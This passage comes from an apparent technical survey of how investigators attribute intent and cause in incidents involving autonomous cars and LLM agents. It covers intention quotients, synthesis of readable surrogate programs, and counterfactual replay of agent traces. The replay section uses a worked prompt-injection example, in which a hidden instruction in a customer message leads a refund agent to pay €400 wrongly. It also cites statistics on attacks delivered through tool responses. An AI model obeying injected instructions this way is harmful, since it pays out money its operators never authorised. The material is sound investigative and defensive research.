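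The thesis also counts an agent as committed to an outcome if, from some step onwards, its quotient stays high whenever the outcome is still open. As printed, the definition lets the investigator start at the last step, when the collision has already happened and the outcome is no longer open. Every car that crashes would then count as committed because there are no open steps to check, just as a would-query about an empty scenario always succeeds. The definition needs to require at least a few steps at which the car could still have changed the outcome.

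### What a wrong environment model does

All these numbers depend on the environment model. Suppose braking on the icy road actually works nine times in ten. The late-braking car's probability of a collision then falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and its quotient over the trace falls from 0.29 to 0.07. The car's actions are the same, but the result changes from "not enough evidence" to evidence of non-intentional behaviour.

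Engineers can measure how slippery a road is, but it is much harder to estimate how likely a particular pedestrian was to step out. Cano Córdoba and colleagues hope that realistic simulators will provide better models. Until then, an investigator could give each uncertain probability a range, as Lally and colleagues do, and report a conclusion only if it holds throughout those ranges. When the ranges are wide, often no conclusion will hold, but that is better than reporting a precise figure based on a guess.

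The investigator also has to express the agent as a policy on the model's states. If the agent is a neural network that receives positions and speeds, the investigator can run it on each relevant state. If it receives camera images, the investigator needs a realistic image for every state. For an agent built on a language model, nobody can list the possible states, so investigators rerun the recorded episode instead.

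### Does behaviour reveal a purpose?

A car trained badly to hit pedestrians would miss many opportunities to do so and have a lower quotient, so it could appear not to intend harm. The thesis gives three reasons why an agent might pursue a goal imperfectly: its training stopped too early, it was balancing several goals, or it learned in an environment slightly different from the real one. Lowering the threshold would catch more of these agents, but it would also catch merely reckless ones. At a threshold of 0.5, for example, the car that ignores the pedestrian would count as acting intentionally.

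A fault can also look like malice. In an example from the thesis, a car's camera misreads 30 as 80 on speed limit signs, so the car speeds up to 80 km/h wherever the limit is 30. The car's quotient for speeding in slow areas would be high, although the rest of its program is designed to obey the limit. Cano Córdoba replies that this is a systematic flaw, equivalent to deliberate speeding for other road users. That is a good reason to take the car off the road, but it only weakly supports treating its maker like somebody who wanted cars to speed. An investigator can distinguish such a fault from intent by checking the camera software's output.

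Side effects cause a similar problem. If the fastest way through a junction is also the most dangerous, a car trained only for speed will have a high quotient for crashing. The investigator can calculate a quotient for each candidate goal, then look for scenarios in which the goals require different actions. The thesis suggests one in which the pedestrian is still far from the crossing. A car that aims to hit them would wait until they were vulnerable, while a reckless one would drive on. The baiting question in the soid crash study relied on the same idea.

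The most fundamental objection to attributing intent to a policy is that intention requires belief. The philosopher Michael Bratman argues that someone who intends an outcome must believe that their actions are a good way to bring it about, and a policy on an MDP contains no beliefs. Cano Córdoba and colleagues accept this and claim only to find evidence of intentional behaviour. Judson and colleagues avoid the question by treating the program as a stand-in for whoever controls it. Their method would then show that a company released a car that behaves as if it were built to cause harm, which can matter in law whether or not the car has a mind.

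Nobody has yet tested whether the quotient matches people's judgments of intent, which would be needed for a fuller validation, according to the thesis. The quotient also can't replace the training records, because a car may never have learned what its developer rewarded, or may have learned dangerous behavior that nobody asked for.

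## Writing a readable program that reproduces the policy

An intention quotient condenses a policy into one number, and a sufficient set covers one decision. To show a court the agent's general rule, an investigator needs something a judge can read, such as a few lines of `if` and `else`. The junction controller already has this form. If the policy is a neural network or a large value table, the investigator can look for a surrogate program, a short readable program that makes the same decisions as the learned policy.

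Program synthesis is the automatic search for a program that meets a requirement, within a grammar that defines which programs are allowed. For the two-unit network, where x1 is the other car's distance and x2 its speed, the grammar might be:

```
program   ::=  move if condition
            |  if x2 <= c then program else program
condition ::=  x1 > a*x2 + b
```

The vertical bar means "or". Suppose a is a whole number from 0 to 3, b is a multiple of 0.1 from −1 to 1, and c is a multiple of 0.1 from 0.1 to 0.9. Then there are 84 one-line programs and 63,504 with a single branch. If each side of the branch can split once more, there are about 36 billion programs.

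*Probably Approximately Correct Explanations of Machine Learning Models via Syntax-Guided Synthesis* (2020) gives two reasons for using a grammar. It lets people build in what they know about the subject, and it makes the search smaller. For an investigator, the grammar also determines which terms the explanation can use. If it leaves out the other car's speed, every surrogate will too.

### Proposing, checking and revising

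The program must make the same decision as the policy at every distance and speed from 0 to 1. Nobody can test a candidate on infinitely many inputs, so counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS) splits the work between a synthesiser and a verifier. The synthesiser proposes a program that fits a list of examples, and the verifier looks for an input on which the program and the policy disagree. If the verifier finds one, it adds that input and the policy's decision to the list, and the synthesiser proposes another program. The loop ends when the verifier proves that no disagreement exists.

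CEGAR uses a similar loop, but it refines a description of a fixed program, whereas CEGIS revises the program itself. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes CEGIS among the ways to produce readable policies. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015) says the verifier is usually a solver and occasionally a person. It also stresses that formal synthesis aims to learn the target exactly.

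Suppose the loop starts with only the logged decision, which was to move at (0.9, 0.6), and tries short programs first. It might go like this:

| Round | Candidate | Counterexample (x1, x2) | Network's decision there | Agreement over all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Move if x1 > 0.8 | (0.9, 0.7) | Wait | 64% |
| 2 | Move if x1 > 3·x2 − 1 | (0.1, 0.2) | Wait | 92% |
| 3 | Move if x1 > x2 + 0.2 | (0.4, 0.3) | Move | 88% |
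| Last | If x2 ≤ 0.5, move when x1 > x2; otherwise move when x1 > 3·x2 − 1 | None | | 100% |

The first candidate fits the incident. To test it, the investigator gives the solver the network's equations and asks for a point where exactly one of `score > 0` and `x1 > 0.8` is true. At (0.9, 0.7), both units output 0.2, so the score is 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2 and the network waits, but the candidate moves.

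After the third round, no one-line program in this grammar fits all four examples, so the synthesiser moves on to programs with a branch. Many of those fit too, and the loop might need several more counterexamples to reach the one in the last row. A little algebra confirms that this program always matches the network:

```
x2 <= 0.5:  h2 = 0, so score = h1
            score > 0  exactly when  x1 > x2

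x2 > 0.5:   h2 = x2 - 0.5, so score = h1 - (2*x2 - 1)
            2*x2 - 1 is positive, so score > 0 needs h1 > 0
            then h1 = x1 - x2  and  score = x1 - 3*x2 + 1
            score > 0  exactly when  x1 > 3*x2 - 1
```

The last line also holds in reverse. Above half speed, 3·x2 − 1 is greater than x2, so any distance that passes the test also makes the first unit active.

Because the four-line program and the network are equivalent, anything the investigator proves about the program's decisions is also true of the network's. The equivalence proof uses exact arithmetic, so rounding could still make their decisions differ on inputs very close to a threshold.

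*Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (Orfanos and Lelis, 2023) uses the same connection to translate ReLU networks directly into oblique decision trees, whose tests compare weighted sums of inputs. It reports short, effective programs for several control problems. But a network of 300 units can have so many activation patterns that the resulting tree is unreadable, and the investigator may have to accept a program that only approximately reproduces the policy.

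### Agreement on average and at the critical moment

Fidelity is the share of inputs on which a surrogate program and the policy choose the same action. The last column of the table gives each candidate's fidelity, assuming every combination of distance and speed is equally likely. The third candidate scores lower than the second, even though it fits one more example. At low speeds, the second candidate moves on some gaps where the network waits, and all its errors are of this kind. Someone who trusted it because of its 92 per cent fidelity would wrongly conclude that the agent is reckless at low speeds.

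A surrogate with high fidelity can still be wrong about the harmful action. For example, the rule "move if d > 3v" could be a surrogate for the junction controller. If 5 per cent of approaching cars signal right, and a fifth of those are at a gap between 1.5 and 3 seconds, the surrogate agrees with the controller 99 per cent of the time. But it waits in both of the crashes, where the controller moved. Harmful incidents often arise in unusual situations, which have little effect on average fidelity.

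Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, prove that a program can choose the same action as a policy in almost every state and still perform far worse. Their example amounts to a long corridor with a prize through a side door near the left end and a slightly smaller prize at the right end. The original policy walks left and takes the door. A program that always walks left differs from it only at the door, but wins nothing because it misses the prize. Always walking right wins nearly as much as the original policy, even though the two disagree almost everywhere. Neither agreement nor reward is therefore enough on its own to show that a program describes the agent.

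Errors also build up over time. If a program agrees with the policy at 99 per cent of steps and its errors are independent, it has a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 steps without an error. After the first error, it may be in a situation the policy would never have reached.

An investigator should therefore check equivalence around the critical moment. This takes one query, which combines the range of scenarios, the encoding of the policy and the surrogate program, and tests whether their decisions can differ. For the two-unit network, the range could be distances from 0.8 to 1 and speeds from 0.5 to 0.7. The first candidate fails this check at (0.9, 0.65), for example, where it moves and the network waits. The second candidate passes. It is wrong elsewhere, but within this range the single line "move if x1 > 3·x2 − 1" reproduces the agent's decisions exactly.

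The range has to cover every scenario for which anyone will cite the program. If the verifier times out, the investigator can try a smaller range.

### Decision trees and racing programs

Most research on surrogate programs aimed instead to replace a network with something easier to verify. VIPER, by Bastani and colleagues, produces a decision tree. It runs the current tree, records the states the tree reaches, and labels each one with the action the network would take. It then fits a new tree to all the states collected so far and repeats, so the examples come to include situations that only the tree's own mistakes would lead to.

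VIPER and an older algorithm, DAGGER, both train a decision tree to imitate the network. DAGGER gives every state equal weight, while VIPER gives more weight to states where the worst action would be much worse than the network's action. A VIPER tree with 769 nodes played the video game Pong perfectly. DAGGER needed 7,967 nodes to do the same.

This weighting is also reasonable for an investigator, because incidents tend to involve decisions with serious consequences. But just before an unavoidable crash, every action leads to the same result, so the weight is zero. The tree can then be wrong about whether the car braked without any penalty, though a court might still want to know.

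Bastani and colleagues also extracted a 31-node tree for a simplified version of Pong. It played perfectly in tests, but the solver Z3 found a case in which the ball starts near the edge of the screen and the paddle swings back and forth and may miss it. The researchers fixed this by adding one condition at the top of the tree, then proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses. The original network did not have this fault, although they could not rule out others. Finding the fault is useful if the tree will replace the network, but an investigator using the tree to explain why the network lost a game could wrongly attribute the loss to this fault.

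*Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) searches for programs, instead of trees, that reproduce the policy of a network driving a simulated racing car. Its grammar, called a sketch, allows `if` statements that switch between standard feedback controllers, with the conditions and constants left open. Like VIPER, the search adds to its data the situations that its own candidates get into. Without this step, it ran for twelve hours without finding a program that could complete a lap.

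One such program controls acceleration using only 2 of the 29 sensors. A reader can see at a glance that it aims for an engine speed of 0.44 on the simulator's scale near the centre line and 0.40 elsewhere.

The programs did not drive like the network, though. On the easier track, the network's lap took 54 seconds and the program's took 62. The network's steering also varied more than four times as much as the program's. On four tracks that neither had seen in training, the network crashed every time, while the programs finished every race. These are good results for Verma and colleagues' purpose, since they used the network to guide the search but chose programs for their reward. But someone investigating one of the network's crashes would learn little from a program that does not crash.

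Even in simple cases, it may be impossible to check such a surrogate against the network. The network for the full game of Pong takes images as input, whereas the tree takes the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle. An investigator would need a formula that links each image to those numbers before a solver could compare the two.

### Learning rules from a few decisive examples

In *Why did you do that?*, Paçacı, Johnson and colleagues (2019) derived a logic program from a network that decides whether a car should go or stop at traffic lights. They trained the network on 45,000 invented examples, which followed fixed rules with 2 per cent random errors. Under these rules, the car should stop for a red light less than 60 metres away and for an amber light between 10 and 80 metres away.

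They first varied the distance in one-metre steps for each colour, and kept only the endpoints and the places where the decision changed. This alone showed that the network had not quite learned the rule in its training data, because at amber its decision changed from go to stop between 8 and 9 metres and back to go between 78 and 79.

The synthesiser could not handle all twelve examples with all the inputs, so the researchers gave it only the four red-light examples. It found a program that stops the car when the distance is below 0.6 (60 metres) and otherwise lets it go. The paper's English and formal-logic versions of this program reverse the rule, so that the car goes when it is closer than 60 metres and stops otherwise, which contradicts the examples. This is probably a write-up error, but in a court report it would make a safe rule look dangerous. An investigator should test the final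 English sentence, as well as the code, against the examples.

Paçacı and colleagues acknowledge that their program describes the examples and is only indirectly linked to the network. They suggest comparing the program and the network on random inputs. Random tests would hit an exception ten centimetres wide in a 100-metre range only about once in a thousand tries, and tests at one-metre steps could miss it. The network has only 22 hidden units, so a verifier that supports its activation functions could probably prove whether the program and the network agree.

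The synthesiser had trouble with just four inputs, so it helps to identify the relevant inputs before looking for a formula. With N true-or-false inputs, there are 2^(2^N) possible decision rules. The halving search of Jha and Lincoln finds one relevant input at a time, then fixes that input at each of its two values and looks for others. If only four of their route planner's 2,500 inputs matter, 2^16 = 65,536 possible rules remain, and a table of 16 rows is enough to state the right one. The explanation can be as short as "the route uses Bridge B because Bridge A is blocked".

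### Neural networks that propose the program

A newer approach is to train a neural network to write the program. *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* (Wang, Bulitko and colleagues, 2026) does this for simulated creatures that look for grass on a grid. Each creature has a network with 11 inputs and 300 weights. The researchers generated random formulas of up to 30 symbols, ran each one on random inputs, and trained a transformer (the type of network behind language models) to recover the formula from the results. The transformer can then propose a formula for a creature's behaviour from its inputs and actions. For example, one formula in their grammar applies `argmax` to the grass levels in five positions, which means "go where there is most grass".

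Wang and colleagues report that the transformer is much faster than a genetic algorithm (a search that mutates and combines candidate programs) and more accurate on average. They measure accuracy by fidelity, so the problem of the critical moment remains.

General language models can write policies too. *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025) prompts them with a description of a planning problem and asks for a solution as a Python program. These programs are new policies rather than copies of a trained one, but an investigator could use a language model as the synthesiser in the counterexample loop. The model would not need to be reliable, because the verifier would reject any program that differs from the policy within the range.

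### Repairing a program from human corrections

Program synthesis can also start from what the agent should have done. Holtz, Guha and Biswas developed SMT-based Robot Transition Repair (SRTR) for robots whose code switches between behaviours when certain conditions hold. A person marks a step in the trace where the robot chose the wrong behaviour and enters the right one. A solver then finds the smallest change to the program's constants that makes the robot choose correctly at that step.

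In an example from Holtz, Guha and Biswas (2018), in *Interactive Robot Transition Repair With SMT*, a football robot keeps approaching the ball when it should kick. SRTR puts the logged values into the code, which leaves conditions on the constants alone:

```
aimMargin > pi/60   and   maxDist > 50
and   0.5*maxDist > 40   and   kickTimeout < 3
```

The robot's `maxDist` was 80, so the third condition failed by the narrowest possible margin. The solver raised `maxDist` to 80.5 and changed nothing else.

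SRTR took 10 milliseconds to raise a robot's success rate in simulation from 44 to 89 per cent. Trying a grid of values gave the same success rate but took 1,300 hours of computing time. On a real robot, three corrections raised the rate from about 25 to 73 per cent, and two more raised it to about 85. The team's more complicated competition robot succeeded about 75 per cent of the time on the same test.

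People's corrections can conflict. Suppose one reviewer says that the junction controller should have waited in both crashes. The first crash, at a gap of two seconds, requires a right-signal threshold of at least 2, and the second, at 2.4 seconds, requires at least 2.4. A second reviewer says that the controller was right to move on an earlier occasion, when a signalling car was 2.2 seconds away. That requires a threshold below 2.2, so no threshold satisfies all three judgments. SRTR uses a MaxSMT solver, which can leave a correction unmet but adds a penalty for doing so, and minimises the sum of the penalties and the size of the changes.

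*SMT-based Robot Transition Repair* (Holtz, Guha and Biswas, 2020) adds a way to list alternative repairs. Each new repair has to satisfy a correction that the previous repair left out, and leave out one that the previous repair satisfied. At the junction, the alternatives would be a threshold of 2.4, which contradicts the second reviewer's judgment, and a threshold of 2, which allows the second crash. The paper also tests a program for overtaking slower cars, where two corrections raised the success rate from 50 to 86 per cent. An expert who had half an hour to adjust the constants by hand reached 71 per cent.

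Such a repair measures how far the program was from behaving acceptably. It does not show that the constant was at fault, because SRTR assumes that the program's structure is sound and changes only its constants. If the program should not have relied on the indicator at all, SRTR would still return a new threshold.

Repairing a neural network this way is much harder because the solver would have to treat its weights as unknowns. An investigator could repair a surrogate program instead, but the repair would affect the agent only if the owner replaced the network with the repaired program.

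### Exact, short and readable

A program that reproduces a complicated policy can rarely be exact, short and valid everywhere. In Pong, where the best score is 21, a VIPER tree needed 127 nodes to score 20 and 769 to score 21. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible balance of size and performance, so some of this length is avoidable. But a tree that controls a simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes and still performed slightly worse than the network.

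A person can follow one path through such a tree. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that this makes a deep tree explainable but not interpretable, because nobody could work through its computations unaided. A short program can also be hard to understand. The racing program fits on a few lines, but one of them multiplies the latest change in engine speed by 48.79, and it is unclear how a judge would interpret that.

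Researchers have tested readability much less than performance. *DiPRL* (2026) describes a method for learning policies as programs, but leaves to future work whether people find these programs easier to understand. It also warns that if the grammar lacks something the best policy needs, such as a loop, the learned program may be readable but perform worse. A surrogate program with the same gap in its grammar would be unfaithful to the agent.

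An investigator can usually give up coverage more safely than exactness, because a court does not need to know how the car behaves on every road. A short program that provably matches the policy in a stated range around the crash can support a finding, and the investigator can write another program if someone asks about a different range.

### Whether the program describes the network

Even an exact surrogate may compute its decisions very differently from the network. The two-unit network contains no `if` statement and never calculates 3·x2 − 1. Another program, "move if x1 > x2 and x1 > 3·x2 − 1", also matches the network everywhere but has no branch on speed. The two programs reach their decisions differently, so they can't both describe how the network works.

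Paçacı and colleagues cite a broader objection from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that explanations of black-box models are often unreliable and misleading, and that critical systems should not use such models. A developer can follow this advice by deploying the readable program itself. The advice comes too late for an incident investigator, who has to explain whichever agent the owner chose.

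The narrower objection doesn't affect many questions about an incident, because they concern only what the policy does, such as whether the car would have waited if the other driver had been going faster. Investigators can answer these questions correctly with any exact surrogate, however it is built. The objection has more force against an approximate surrogate, which may differ from the network in both its computation and its decisions. It also matters when an engineer wants to know which part of the network to change, since the surrogate's branches need not correspond to any part of the network.

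Some researchers are trying to recover the network's own procedure. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) translates transformers into a version of RASP, a small programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. The translation preserves the network's behaviour exactly under a simplifying assumption about one type of layer, and the method often reduces the translated program to a short one. So far this works for small models trained on formal problems, which are much simpler than a network that drives a car.

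## Investigating an agent built on a large language model

Suppose a shop's customer-service agent refunds €400 for an order that arrived on time. A language model reads the conversation and writes the next action, and a short program carries it out:

```
reply = model(conversation)
if reply.tool == "refund":
    if reply.amount <= 100 or approved:
        pay(reply.order, reply.amount)
    else:
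        ask_manager()
```

Another part of the program sets `approved` to true when a manager approves a refund. An investigator can use program analysis to find out why the program made the payment, but needs experiments to find out why the model generated the request for it.

### Why the model stays out of the formula

Nobody can yet encode a whole language model as a formula and use a solver to analyze it, partly because of the model's size. The best tool in the competition that Ladner and colleagues describe failed on more than a third of the queries about small vision transformers. Llama 3 8B, a small language model by current standards, has about 100,000 times as many parameters as those networks.

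Attention, the operation that lets a transformer use information from other tokens when processing each token, is also harder to encode than a ReLU unit. It scores a pair of tokens by multiplying numbers computed from one by numbers computed from the other. If the investigator treats both tokens as unknowns, the score contains nonlinear terms like 6xy. The model then applies an exponential function to the scores and multiplies the results by more unknowns.

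Each token the model generates also becomes part of its input for the next, so the formula for a 300-token reply would need 300 linked copies of the network. Sampling adds a problem that a faster solver would not fix. The model gives every possible reply some probability unless the settings rule out unlikely tokens, so a might-query would nearly always return yes, as it would for a controller that sometimes acts at random.

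Finally, the changes an investigator wants to make to a text are hard to express as a range of numbers. "Distance from 10 to 20 metres" describes a set of traffic situations, but no numerical range contains all the politer versions of a complaint and nothing else. An investigator can test fifty alternative messages, but the results prove nothing about other messages. Ranges over the numbers that represent tokens inside the model include many points that match no token, so a counterexample might not correspond to any message a person could type.

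### Proofs about the surrounding code

The investigator can instead treat the model's reply as an input to the rest of the program, like the label from a camera network. A factual query fixes the reply at its logged value. Leaving the reply unconstrained gives a stronger result, because the solver must then cover everything the model could have written.

In the log, `approved` is true, although no manager had looked at this order. The solver proves that if `approved` had been false, the program would always have consulted a manager about a refund above €100, so the payment depended on that variable. A might-query about two requests in a row then finds the fault. After a manager approves one customer's refund, nothing sets `approved` back to false, so the program will pay the next customer any amount the model specifies. This fault is in the program and would remain with a better model, even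 if that model never exposed it.

*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) builds a verification method on the same division. A skill is a package of written instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular job. Its manifest lists the capabilities it needs, such as reading files or connecting to the internet. The scripts are ordinary programs, so an analyser can compute a set that includes every effect they could have. The method treats the model as an adversary that may request anything, and does not try to verify it. It assumes only that every tool call passes through a gate before it takes effect.

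The property to prove is capability containment, which means that every capability that appears in a run is on the manifest's list. One layer analyses the scripts. Another checks the type of each tool call and rejects any that needs an undeclared capability. A third uses an SMT solver to look for bad sequences of calls up to a fixed length. The gate keeps this search small because the solver only has to distinguish the declared capabilities and one symbol for everything else. With ten declared capabilities and eight calls, there are 11^8, or about 214 million, possible sequences.

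Taken literally, Metere's definition counts even requests that the gate refuses, so an adversarial model could violate containment just by asking for something. An investigator would do better to state the property for executed actions only. Containment also doesn't show whether an action was appropriate. The €400 payment would satisfy it, since a refund agent has permission to make refunds.

### Rules over traces

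Some requirements concern a whole run instead of a single call. For example, the five payments of €100 in a row that the program above would allow without a manager are each within the limit. A suitable rule would be that the total refunded on an order never exceeds its price. Another might be that the agent looks up an order before refunding it:

```
for every step t that refunds order x,
there is a step s < t that looks up order x
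```

Checking such a rule against a log takes only a simple calculation, but to prove that no run could break it, the investigator has to analyse the program around the model, allowing for any reply the model might give. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) note in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that developers often inspect traces by eye but rarely turn what they look for into automatic checks. If the shop's engineers had written these rules before the incident, an investigator could have run them on the log immediately.

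Many useful rules include a condition that no ordinary program can evaluate. In *Diagnosing with Insights*, Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) define "neural invariants" for ten kinds of failure, one of which is an action that does not fit the reasoning just before it. The rule for this failure is an exact logical formula, which is violated if any action step and the reasoning step before it are not `aligned`. However, `aligned` is evaluated by prompting a language model to answer true or false.

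A solver can show that the rule follows from the judging model's verdicts, but not that the verdicts are right. If the model judges each step correctly 95 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it has about a 5 per cent chance of judging a 60-step trace without a mistake. An investigator should therefore report separately which rules a program checked and which a model judged. Code could check simple cases of some failures that Bi and colleagues send to a model, such as an agent repeating the same tool call with the same arguments.

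Bi and colleagues' system can still help to narrow a search. They tested it on Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs in which people marked the step with the decisive mistake (Zhang and colleagues, *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, 2025). *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best model reading the logs alone found the right step 14.2 per cent of the time. Bi and colleagues report accuracies of 25 to 78 per cent on the 126 runs from automatically designed agent systems, but 22 to 34 per cent on the 58 runs from systems that people had designed.

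### Rerunning the episode many times

Counterfactual replay uses an experiment instead of a proof. The investigator restores everything to its state just before step k, changes one thing and lets the agent continue. Because the model samples its replies, one rerun shows little, so the investigator runs the agent many times with the change and many times without it, and compares how often the harm occurs.

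Suppose the customer's message contained a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The investigator restores the conversation to the moment after the message arrived and runs the agent 20 times. The agent issues the wrong refund in 18 of those runs. When the investigator deletes the instruction and repeats the test, it does so in 3 of 20.

```
difference      =  18/20 - 3/20  =  0.90 - 0.15  =  0.75
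standard error  =  sqrt(0.90*0.10/20 + 0.15*0.85/20)  =  0.104
95% interval    =  0.75 ± 1.96*0.104,  about 0.55 to 0.95
```

The instruction clearly made the refund much more likely, but the agent also made the mistake in three runs without the instruction. Twenty runs per condition are too few to detect a weak influence. If removing the instruction had reduced the harmful runs only from 18 to 16, the difference would have been 0.10 ± 0.22, which is compatible with no effect. The approximation also fails at the extremes. If all 20 runs had been harmful with the instruction and none without it, the interval would have had zero width, even though some uncertainty would remain.

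The tools must not act on the real world during these reruns, or the shop would pay the customer again each time. Shah uses simulated tools for this reason and does not cover real tools that have side effects. The investigator then has to show that the simulated payment system responds as the real one did.

The comparison measures what the agent tends to do from a given state, not what would have happened in this particular run. In *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026) try to answer that narrower question. They save the sampling noise, which Karvonen and colleagues regenerate from the seed, and reuse it after changing the prompt. The agent's surroundings are random too, so they use a simulator to estimate which random conditions fit the log.

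In tests with an emulated 5G base station, predictions of data speed and delay made with this method had 46 and 33 per cent less error, respectively, than running the system again with the new prompt. But an investigator can use the method only if the operator saved the noise or the seed. Its results also depend on the sampling procedure, because two procedures can give every token the same probability but respond differently to a changed prompt.

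### Why resampling can point to the wrong step

An investigator with no particular cause in mind might resample each step in turn, asking the same model to decide again with nothing else changed. If the harm rate drops, the step seems to matter. Shah shows that this can mislead because resampling one step also makes the agent redo every later decision.

Suppose the agent looks up the order, decides to refund it and calls the refund tool. Each time it repeats the decision step, it has a 30 per cent chance of choosing the refund, whatever happened during the lookup. It always carries out its decision.

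| Step resampled | Decided again as a result | Harm rate | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | Lookup, decision, tool call | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Decide to refund | Decision, tool call | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Call the refund tool | Tool call | 1.0 | 0 |

The lookup had no influence, yet it appears to matter as much as the decision. To correct for this, Shah chooses the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. Here that step is the decision, the last point at which deciding again could still have saved the run.

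One weakness of the rule is that its answer can depend on the number of reruns. Suppose the agent reverses its decision in 5 per cent of cases just before it calls the tool. With 20 reruns, the investigator would probably miss this and choose the decision. With 1,000, the effect would be clear, and the investigator would choose the tool call instead. Setting a minimum effect size in advance would prevent this.

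Resampling one step at a time also gives misleading totals when two mistakes cause harm only together. In one of Shah's artificial test cases, the published figures imply that each of two steps goes wrong 30 per cent of the time when resampled. Resampling from the first step gives a harm rate of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, an effect of 0.91. Resampling only the second gives 0.3, an effect of 0.70. The two effects add up to 1.61, far more than the 0.91 that the steps contribute together. Shapley values divide the total properly:

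```
neither step held:  0.09     one held:  0.30     both held:  1.00

value of each step  =  average of (0.30 - 0.09) and (1.00 - 0.30)
                    =  0.455
```

Shah's program estimated 0.44 and 0.45, so it recovered the known answer. But Shah validated it only on artificial cases like this one, not on real failures.

### Repair is weak evidence without a control

Bonagiri and colleagues ask a language model for three small corrections to each step of a failed run. They call a step causally responsible if at least one correction turns the failure into a success. The corrections repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 43 per cent.

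Only the programming tasks had an executor that could rerun the corrected steps. On the other three benchmarks, which account for 354 of the 555 repairs, a model predicted the outcome instead. An investigator would still need to test a predicted success. The counts for the programming tasks also need checking, because the paper lists 947 tasks but 523 passes and 488 failures, which total 1,011.

A repair can succeed without identifying a cause of the failure. On the programming tasks, a simpler method that makes the model revise its whole answer, without singling out any step, repaired 80 per cent of the failures, compared with 41 per cent for CausalFlow.

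*ReplayRCA* adds the missing control. Its test cases come from a simulated back office for an online shop, where agents repeatedly failed 62 tasks. A second model reads each failed run and produces a diagnosis, which consists of a step and one replacement action. The researchers let the agent continue five times from the replacement and, as the control, five times from its original action. They score the diagnosis by the difference in success rate between the two sets of runs.

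The control matters because agents often recover when a run is restarted, even without a correction. When the researchers restarted runs at random steps with the original action, the agents succeeded 27.7 per cent of the time. At that rate, at least one of three useless corrections would appear to work in 1 − 0.723³, or 62 per cent, of cases. In one late-delivery task, seven models proposed a different email at step 43, which succeeded in five runs out of five, compared with one for the original action. Another model proposed a different refund at step 42, which reduced the number of successes from three to none.

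The best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 points, but none of the differences between models remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When the researchers gave one model the same cases again, it chose the same step only 74 per cent of the time. A party to a dispute could therefore ask the model several times and submit the diagnosis it liked best, so an investigator who uses a model this way should report every answer.

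The results also show how much the scoring method matters. According to a study that *ReplayRCA* cites, always naming the last step is right 67 to 96 per cent of the time in existing benchmarks that compare answers with labels. In *ReplayRCA*, forcing a strong model to choose the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points. But *ReplayRCA* acknowledges that a step where a run can be repaired is not necessarily where the problem began.

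### Checking the restored state

A rerun is informative only if it starts from the state the agent was actually in. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) proposes a reporting standard for this. Anyone who claims that an agent failed because of something in its history should restore a state from the middle of the run, change only that part of the history, and continue the run. They should also publish a replay certificate, which is the measured rate at which restored runs agree with the original when nothing has been changed.

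The proposal distinguishes four ways to change the history. For the refund agent, they might look like this:

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Repair an error | Correct a wrong delivery date in the conversation |
| Change the source | Attribute the same sentence to the customer instead of a tool |
| Insert a placebo | Replace the hidden instruction with harmless text of equal length |
| Inject an error | Add the wrong date to a run that went well |

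The placebo tests whether the content of the instruction mattered or just the presence of extra text. Repairing an error is riskier if the error has already changed something outside the conversation. If the investigator deletes a refund from the conversation but leaves it in the payment records, the agent faces a contradiction that could not have occurred in the original run.

To show why a certificate is necessary, Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes fail at random. They replaced the language model with a fixed program so that only the environment could cause differences. The restored copies matched one another and their saved data were identical, but they differed from the live run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. The snapshots had left out the current position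 in the stream of random numbers. Once they saved that too, every copy matched the live run.

Comparing copies with each other would never have revealed this error. Comparing final results would not have revealed it either, because the task's outcome was the same every time. The experiment does not show how often such a mismatch would change a real model's behaviour, but an investigator can easily run the same check on their own environment.

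The pair also give an example of what can go wrong without an intervention. In a large set of recorded attacks on agents, 84.6 per cent of the classified tasks delivered the attack through responses from online services. That route accounted for 84.9 per cent of the attacks that succeeded, which is nearly the same share, so the success figure doesn't show that agents are especially vulnerable to such responses.

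Who&When Pro, a 2026 benchmark by Liu and colleagues, avoids disputed labels by creating failures with a known cause. As Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe it, the researchers replay a recorded run exactly up to a chosen step and then inject one error, which gave them 12,326 labelled failures. These labels are more reliable than a person's opinion about a finished transcript, but injected errors may be easier or harder to find than the ones agents make on their own. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no measured replay certificate for this benchmark or for the other replay methods they reviewed.

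Thorough replay takes many reruns. Testing two changes at each of 60 steps, with 20 reruns per change, takes 2,400, not counting the controls. Cha, Weon and Kang (2026), in *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces*, trained a program to predict which events replay would show to be most influential. On kinds of traces it had not seen before, it found 93 per cent of the top five. Such predictions can help an investigator choose which steps to rerun, but they are not evidence about the incident. Testing many steps also produces false alarms. If none of 60 steps had any effect, about three would still pass a test at the 95 per cent level, so the investigator should confirm any promising step with fresh reruns.

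### The Hugging Face inquiry

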